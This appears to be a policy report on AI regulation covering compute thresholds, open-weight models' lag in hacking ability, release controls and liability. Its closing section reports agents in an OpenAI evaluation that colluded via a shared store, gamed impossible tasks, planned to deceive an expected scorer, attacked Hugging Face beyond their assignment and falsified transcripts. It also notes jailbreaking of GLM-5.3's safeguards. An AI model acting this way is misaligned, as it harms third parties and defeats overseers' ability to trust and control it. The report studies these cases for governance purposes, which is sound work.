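Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises as developers find better data, model designs and training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it has fallen tenfold is:

years = log(10) / log(r)

Estimates of r differ widely. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. A later paper involving Epoch, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from many tests and put the fall at about sixfold a year. That figure depends on how well the combined scores represent capability, and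 on outside estimates of compute, because companies seldom disclose how much they use.

In 2025, Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls for later developers. He suggested a rate of about 60-fold a year, but warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. This rate should be higher than the rate at which the leaders improve, because developers who are catching up can copy published methods and learn from stronger models' outputs.

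| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a capability to go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The last figure is about what one H100 can compute in a day. Training a model equal to the best of 2023 with so little compute seems implausible, so the 60-fold rate probably cannot last for three years. Even at the sixfold rate, training such a model would take fewer than the 10²³ operations that the Commission associates with general-purpose AI.

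Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or about tenfold every year and a half. Companies usually used efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than cheaper ones. A fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated in two ways. It covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and it misses models trained with less compute that can do what frontier models could do when lawmakers chose the number.

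More capable models don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch inferred this because OpenAI had not published the figures. It explained that OpenAI got better returns from additional training after pretraining than from a larger pretraining run. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because the later stages of training would soon need huge amounts of compute too. The finding shows that officials could not have ranked the two models' capabilities by training compute, though it doesn't show that GPT-5 fell below any legal threshold.

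### Capability gained at inference

A user can let a trained model work for longer or have it attempt the same problem several times. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, and a computer can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

None of this adds to training compute, and it uses little compute by comparison. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks. Processing that many tokens would take the model with 100 billion weights about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, at two operations per weight for each token. That is roughly 1/450,000 of the compute used to pretrain it.

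Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published in early 2025, that a shift in compute towards inference could undermine governance that relies on training thresholds. He distinguished inference by customers after release from inference by developers during training. When customers use more inference, a model's capability depends partly on how much each of them spends on it, so a model below the threshold could outperform one above it. Ord thought the effects of inference during training were harder to predict, because a developer can use a model's lengthy reasoning to produce training material for a better one.

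The Commission's guidelines, which appeared a few months later, partly address the use of inference during training. A developer that generates private data with a model must count the inference, which can be most of the computation. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The inference to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that ignored the inference would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation.

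Customers' inference is harder to include in a compute threshold, because the developer cannot know in advance how much each customer will use. Total use would also measure a model's popularity rather than its capability, since a million short conversations don't make a model better at hacking. A threshold for inference on a single task would make more sense, but only the company running the model could check it, and users could avoid it by dividing a task into smaller ones.

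Inference also helps more with some tasks than others. A hacker can discard failed attempts with little loss, whereas someone designing a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to learn which design is right. Training thresholds therefore lose more of their value for cyberattacks than for biology. Each user also has to pay for the extra computation or own the chips, so a capability that needs a lot of inference is less widely available than one the model shows in a short answer.

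### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher answers many questions, and the developer adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word fragment, which contain more information than the answer alone.

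Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ operations training a teacher model with 500 billion weights. Generating 2 trillion word fragments with the teacher takes about 2 × 10²⁴ more operations, and training a student model with 20 billion weights on that text takes another 2.4 × 10²³. The Commission's rules don't count the teacher's training toward the student's total, and they count the operations spent generating the text only if the text is private. The student's total is therefore 2.24 × 10²⁴ if the text is private, which is less than a quarter of the threshold for systemic risk, and 2.4 × 10²³ if the text is public.

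Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training on generated data raised a small model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45 to 68 per cent. The model had 1.3 billion weights, and the extra training used about 2 per cent of its original compute. Developers had previously needed models with about 34 billion weights to reach 80 per cent. But good results on one kind of problem don't make a small model as capable as the model that generated its training data, and small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason well across different subjects.

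Counting the teacher's training compute as part of the student's would close the gap in the rules but create a worse problem. Every student of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would start above the threshold, even a tiny one that only corrects spelling. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This would exclude trivial students, but a fixed sum of money would become outdated as distillation became cheaper, much like a fixed number of operations.

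A company that trains on answers from a rival's closed model should count the compute used to generate the private answers, but it may not know how large the rival's model is. The Commission allows approximations, though a regulator has little to check them against when the model's size is secret.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a large model in one data centre, or a few with very fast connections, because the chips must constantly exchange their adjustments to the weights. Distributed training reduces the need for those connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and periodically combines its adjustments with those of the other sites. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which they had tested only on small models. It let eight groups of chips exchange information 500 times less often than usual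 without making the model worse. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion word fragments, using chips across three continents. The training took 6 × 10²² operations by the standard estimate.

Splitting a training run across several compute providers makes it harder to detect if the developer doesn't report it, though it doesn't change what the developer legally has to count. A run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about 23 days. A developer could instead rent 500 chips from each of 20 providers for the same period, and each provider would see only a twentieth of the work.

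Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could identify their large customers, as banks do, and that officials could keep a database of large computing clusters. Both methods work less well when the computing is split among small sites in different countries. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand cloud companies' data, and Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements. They therefore also recommend protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, neither of which requires officials to find the chips.

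Distributed training is a much smaller problem for laws like SB 53 than it would be for an international limit on training. Those laws mainly apply to well-known companies with many employees who could report a hidden project. Under an international limit, a government that wanted to cheat could spread the work across sites that inspectors didn't know about.

### The threshold as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. They argued that compute can identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, but that officials should use other evidence to decide what precautions a model needs. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the threshold covers some harmless models, because the next stage of scrutiny will clear them. Heim later co-wrote the study with Erben, which recommends that thresholds stop tracking a fixed level of capability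 and instead identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

This defence works well when crossing the threshold leads only to a notification. It is weaker for the AI Act, where a provider takes on all the duties immediately and keeps them unless the Commission accepts its objection. The defence also barely addresses models that the filter misses. Regulators can correct a false alarm by reviewing the model, but the filter gives them no reason to review a model it didn't flag.

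How lawmakers should respond to efficiency gains depends on which models they want to find. If they want every model above a certain level of capability, they have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. But the threshold would soon cover a great many models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations and another 126 that might have been, The Stack reported. Regulators could not examine that many thoroughly, and small companies and universities would face duties designed for the largest developers.

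If lawmakers want to regulate only the newest and most advanced models, the threshold has to rise over time. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's figure to 10²⁶ floating-point operations and reviewing it twice a year. They also suggest keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then rise automatically, but a company's duties could change because a competitor had trained a larger model, and officials would need to know the size of training runs that companies keep secret. The AI Act suits a focus on the newest models because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced ones. However, a higher threshold would exempt older models that may still be dangerous.

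Counting more kinds of compute would help with gaps such as the exception for public data, but it can't solve the problem of efficiency. Including failed experiments and research would also make the count reflect the company's total effort more than any particular model, and officials can measure that effort more simply through spending, under a company-based rule.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, taking into account its benchmark results, the tools it can use and how many businesses use it. This is the best available remedy for a small model with dangerous skills, but it is slow. The Commission has to notice the model first, and the heavier duties begin only once it has told the provider of its decision, by which time people may already have downloaded the weights.

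The lower threshold of 10²³ could help officials notice such models sooner. Most providers of models above it must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, including a figure for training compute. Officials could compare those figures with independent test results and look first at the models that do unusually well for their compute. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their models already pose systemic risk, so officials would have to estimate the compute of the exempt models themselves.

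## How capabilities spread after they first appear

Proliferation is the spread of a capability from the developer that first achieves it to other people. A rule that binds a few leading companies can contain a dangerous capability only while nobody else has it. Capabilities spread by four main routes, which call for different instruments.

| Route | What happens | Instruments that could slow it | Main weakness |
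|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Another developer trains a model with the same capability | Chip export controls, licences for large training runs, a treaty | The rival may have nearly finished already |
| Open release | A developer publishes the weights | A licence or compulsory tests before publication, liability | The law may not reach the developer |
| Theft or leak | Somebody copies the weights without permission | Security duties, audits, criminal law | One success is enough |
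| Falling cost | More people can afford to train or run a capable model | Chip controls, which raise the cost for some buyers | Better methods spread as ideas |

A second developer can independently reach a similar capability within weeks of the first. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, so stricter rules on theft or open release would not have delayed it.

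Leaks can spread capabilities just as quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network.

The routes can also overlap, as when a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model, a form of distillation that most sellers forbid. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this copying, because the developer needs only a customer account.

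### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers can measure the spread of capabilities through open release fairly well, because anybody can test a published model. They usually express the lag between closed and open models as the time since the best closed model performed about as well as the best open one does now.

Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), published by Epoch AI, uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and measured the lag from the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of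 the recalculations. The average lag is four months under this lenient test, and six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. In July 2026 AISI compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks. In the network simulation "The Last Ones", it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulation it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led in hacking. DeepSeek was therefore further behind than AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months suggests.

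AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also assessed GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the most recent estimate, applying a hacking-only version of Epoch's index to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Open models | Lag in general capability | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | |
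| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months | |
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI (2026) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's general figure rose by a month, while AISI's figure for hacking fell by two or three months. The tests differ so much that a shift of a month or two may not reflect a real change in the lag.

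The true lag may well be longer than Epoch's figure. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be artificial, because people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosts, which may run them badly. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, so a capability may exist for months before anyone starts measuring the lag.

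A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general capability only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached the same score. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### A hacking capability from April 2026

Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in April 2026. If open models trail by 4 to 7 months, they should have had a similar capability between August and November. AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would repeat so large a jump.

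The first open model to complete the simulation came slightly early. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the simulation in one of ten attempts. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the leading US models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

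GLM-5.3 came closer. On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and may benefit from alarm about open models. But Nathan Lambert, who thinks people have exaggerated the danger of such models, also puts GLM-5.3 at the level of Mythos Preview.

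Other tests are less clear. If Barry's lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios set by the testing firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open model. In November the firm Vals ran a DeepSeek model through two simulated network attacks. The model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 81 per cent for an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The forecast of August to November was therefore about right, though whether open models fully matched Mythos Preview depends on the test.

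Few laws could have taken effect in that time. Even the EU's ban on "nudification" apps took over eight months from Parliament's vote, and Illinois's audits will take about twice as long to begin. The US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 within days, but it used powers it already had. A legislature that wants to influence the release of dangerous models therefore has to give officials the necessary powers before anyone knows which model will require them.

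Closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so open models would gain this capability between January and April 2027 if the lag stays the same.

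### Cheaper training and cheaper use

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why falling costs spread old capabilities without eliminating the leaders' advantage. They distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that every developer can get more capability from the compute it already has.

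Suppose training becomes three times as efficient. A developer that has enough compute for 10²⁵ operations can now train a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁵. A leader that has enough for 10²⁶ can train one that used to take 3 × 10²⁶, so it is still ahead and will probably be the first to discover what models at that level can do.

Epoch's data suggest that the access effect can be strong. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, which is well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. By these estimates, Kimi would fall below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk and GPT-5 above it. However, Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot may have benefited from methods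 or outputs that other companies had paid to develop.

Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument implies that governments can learn about future dangers by watching the developers with the most compute. That works only if those developers test for the right things and report what they find. It also works less well for tasks where extra compute no longer helps, because smaller developers can then catch up completely.

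The cost of using a trained model is harder to summarise. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2025 that the price per token of matching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The cost of completing a task can still rise, because newer models often write much more reasoning before they answer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model uses twenty times as many, the task costs twice as much.

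AISI's hacking tests give different savings from open models depending on whether one compares the price of tokens or of completed tasks.

| Closed and open model | Cost of processing 100 million tokens | Cost per task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 (1.8 times cheaper) | $15.17 and $6.12 (2.5 times cheaper) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 (71 times cheaper) | $12.50 and $0.28 (45 times cheaper) |

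Open models aren't always cheaper to use than closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial in which the security company A Security planted flaws in web applications. Among the open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, while GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model at $9.54. These figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. For a regulator worried about misuse, the cost per completed attack is a more useful measure than token use, because it matters more to a criminal.

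### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its filters or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because other people can copy the weights and run the model on private computers.

The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but users with the weights can often reverse this training easily, and they may not need to reverse it. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests with simple methods that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

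A government could order websites to remove the weights and forbid companies to use them. This might work on a bank or hospital, which has auditors and a reputation to protect, but it would do little about a criminal who already has a copy. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use, though lawful, is hard to track. Its recommendations include finding out which models organisations are running.

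### Encryption software in the 1990s

The US government has tried before to control software that anybody could copy. In the early 1990s its export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. Officials wanted to keep foreign governments and criminals from sending messages that American intelligence agencies could not read.

Export rules on encryption failed to stop people who gave the software away. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and legally rebuilt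 the program from it.

The export rules worked better against companies, but they left foreign customers with far weaker protection for their purchases and passwords. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption keys in the United States and exported one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying the possibilities on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Some websites still supported the weak keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

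The government also faced a constitutional challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that source code was speech and that the licence rules were censorship. An appeals panel agreed with him in 1999. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court could rule again. Companies could then export most retail encryption after a single review.

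Model weights are easier to control than encryption was, at least before they are published. A good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but recreating a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power. The free speech argument may also be weaker, because people can read source code but can't read billions of weights in any useful sense. These differences matter much less once the weights are published, because copying the weights is nearly as easy as copying PGP. The encryption case therefore supports acting before release and gives little reason to expect export controls to achieve much afterwards.

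### Controlling release and preparing for it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of CSET argues that governments should rely less on stopping proliferation. As training gets cheaper, a government would need to control more and more people to contain a capability. Toner thinks it is more realistic, and less authoritarian, to strengthen defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

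Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar open models appeared. The defenders still had to get the flaws fixed and the fixes installed.

Those fixes can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive them* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes some security fixes before it sends them to users. With about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws and built an attack that could steal files from anyone who visited a malicious website. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that the median wait for a Firefox fix was 19 days, and that businesses often take weeks or months to repair their own systems.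 Z.ai's two-week delay was therefore shorter than the typical wait in a browser that updates itself. Mozilla has started issuing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, which is the kind of adaptation Toner has in mind.

People still dispute how much the buffer achieved in 2026. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Lambert wrote that a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, because the open model had caused little visible harm. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but is less confident in it. Disclosures can come from defenders as easily as from attackers, so the wave doesn't prove that open models did much damage. But the calm in September is also weak evidence for Lambert's original argument, because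 defenders had more than four months to prepare for GLM-5.3 and would have had none if Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

A buffer is also useful only if defenders can act within it. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but a vaccine against a novel pathogen takes much longer. Small organisations may be unprepared however long the buffer lasts, because they have few security staff and no access to restricted models. The case for controlling release is therefore strongest where the harm would be severe and defences would take a long time to put in place.

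The leading open models in these tests all come from China, and an American or European ban on releasing open models wouldn't stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing weights at home. It could also leave businesses more dependent on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee already complains that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the price buyers want.

A ban on open models would also sacrifice their benefits. AISI notes that users can run open models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular jobs, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research requires access to weights. Defenders also benefit from low prices. In A Security's trial, DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 matched or beat all five closed models tested at finding planted flaws, although the trial left out Anthropic's models.

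Governments can prepare while temporarily limiting release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai used its two-week delay to have vetted security partners evaluate the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for as long as they use the most capable hacking models. A law could require such a delay for models that perform well on hacking tests, and base its length on how long fixes for important software take to reach users. The law would bind only developers the government can reach, but each month of delay would give defenders another month before anyone could download those developers' weights.

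## How the method of building AI shapes its risks

Delaying a model's open release doesn't prevent harms that can occur without anyone downloading it, and some of these harms don't require a criminal. A bank can refuse loans unfairly using a model that only it has, and agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face. Which of these harms a system can cause depends considerably on how its developer built it.

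A paradigm is the prevailing method of building AI systems. A technology's risk profile is the kind, size, cause, timing and reversibility of the harm it can do. The table describes the risk profiles of three paradigms by answering five questions about each.

| Question | Systems that score or classify people | Language models that answer requests | Agents that act with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | An institution that relies on a wrong or unfair score | A user who misuses an answer or trusts a wrong one | The agent, sometimes against everybody's wishes |
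| How large can it be? | Modest for most people, but repeated across thousands | Anything from bad advice to an epidemic | Anything from a deleted file to attacks on many networks |
| When does it arise? | After an institution adopts the system, often unnoticed | When somebody acts on the answer | Whenever the agent runs, including in training and tests |
| Who could have prevented it? | The institution and its supplier | The developer and the user | The developer, or whoever gave the agent its access |
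| Can anyone undo it? | Often, with a new decision or money | Sometimes for bad advice, never for an epidemic | Partly, since owners can restore files but cannot recall stolen data |

AI systems carry different risks largely because they are trained differently. Developers train scoring systems on past cases, so these systems can learn to repeat the unfair decisions of earlier officials. A language model picks up knowledge from its training text that nobody chose to give it. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to cheat if the program that scores its actions rewards cheating.

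The paradigms overlap. A chatbot that ranks job applicants is a language model used as a scoring system, and most agents are language models with further training and access to tools. Lawmakers therefore have to consider what a system does as well as how its developer built it.

### Choosing between liability and safety regulation

The legal economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four conditions that should decide between liability and safety rules.

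- Unequal knowledge: if companies understand a risk better than officials do, liability lets them choose their own precautions. If officials understand it better, they should set the rules.
- Inability to pay: a company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.
- Escape from suit: a company also has too little reason to be careful if victims may never identify it or prove what it did.
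- Administrative cost: lawsuits cost money mainly after somebody has suffered harm, whereas a regulator must also inspect companies that never cause any.

A simple calculation shows how much inability to pay and escape from suit can weaken liability when they occur together. Under liability alone, a company can expect to pay:

expected payment = p × q × min(h, a)

Suppose an AI company could take a precaution that would cut the probability of a $100 billion accident from 2 to 1 per cent. This would reduce the expected harm to the public by $1 billion. If the company could pay at most $10 billion and there were an even chance that the victims would sue and win, the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $50 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on it. A regulator could order the precaution, but only if officials knew that it existed and worked.

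The two instruments can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. The table applies his conditions to the three paradigms.

| Condition | Scoring systems | Language models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk? | The institution using the system | The developer about the model, the government about weapons | The developer, though it may not know what its agents did |
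| Could the responsible party pay? | Usually | Yes for bad advice, no for an epidemic | Yes for most break-ins, no for a long national power cut |
| Would it face a suit? | Seldom, because people don't know why they were refused | Seldom for serious crimes, because the culprit hides | Only if somebody traces the agent |
| What would administration cost? | A lot for courts, if each claim is small | Little to inspect a few developers, a lot to check every use | Little to inspect a few laboratories, a lot to read every record |
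| Suitable instruments | Disclosure duties, audits and liability | Safety rules for severe misuse, liability for ordinary errors | Rules on containment and reporting, with liability |

### Scores that people cannot challenge

Liability is of little use to people who don't know that a computer scored them. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit applications for checking, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials who reviewed the high-scoring applications got no explanation of the scores. In the wider scandal, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay large sums. The model was only one cause, and harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered each wronged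 parent €30,000, but this was little help to families that had already broken up under the strain.

The Dutch state could afford to pay, and it knew more about its own decisions than any outsider did. But it could escape lawsuits because parents could not find out why officials had singled them out. A duty to give notice and explain adverse decisions, like the one in Colorado's new law, would address that problem directly. An audit could also reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see.

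### A biology trial with 153 novices

The main worry about language models is that they help people do serious harm they couldn't do alone. Researchers call this help uplift. Benchmarks can't measure it, because they test the model without the person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial designed to measure uplift in a real laboratory.

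In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that simulate how a biologist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants any methods or told them which materials to use. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

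Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks to get a somewhat more informative estimate. They estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

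The trial is good evidence that a chatbot from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out that the chatbot helped them moderately, and it doesn't show what later models can do or how much they help trained biologists. Better models could correct wrong sequences more easily than they could improve a novice's manual skills through a screen.

Despite this uncertainty, Shavell's conditions favour safety regulation for this kind of misuse. Nobody could pay for the damage from an epidemic, the culprit might never be found, and governments know things about biological weapons that AI companies don't. The size of the uplift matters more for how strict the rules should be than for whether to choose safety regulation. A moderate uplift could justify filters, which inconvenience few users, but it would be a weaker reason to keep a useful model off the market.

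### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to an evaluation of whether agents could exploit known software flaws. On 8 July OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed one another's activity in a shared software store and started leaving messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

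The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the test required. However, their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check. Large groups of agents still worked on deceiving the check they expected, and some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information.

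On 11 July about 700 agents joined in attacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. They did so even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined.

The damage appears to have been limited. Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 actions but found no effect on its customers' other models and data, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

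Reinforcement learning could plausibly explain the cheating. If a training task is impossible, a model can earn a high score only by cheating, so training on many such tasks would teach it to cheat. But nobody has shown that this happened to OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs cause cheating.

Incidents at other companies seem to have had simpler causes. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which a configuration error let models reach the internet. The models then got into other organisations' systems through weak passwords and unprotected access points. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model entered three companies' systems after guessing login details that it treated as part of the test. Inspecting the test environments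 might have prevented these incidents. In OpenAI's case, better isolation would have helped, but the agents also carried on after recognising that the target was off limits.

### Which rules covered the attack

The attack came mainly from an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule that applies only to products on sale would not have covered that model. Reporting duties can apply before a product goes on sale, but their definitions fit the incident poorly.

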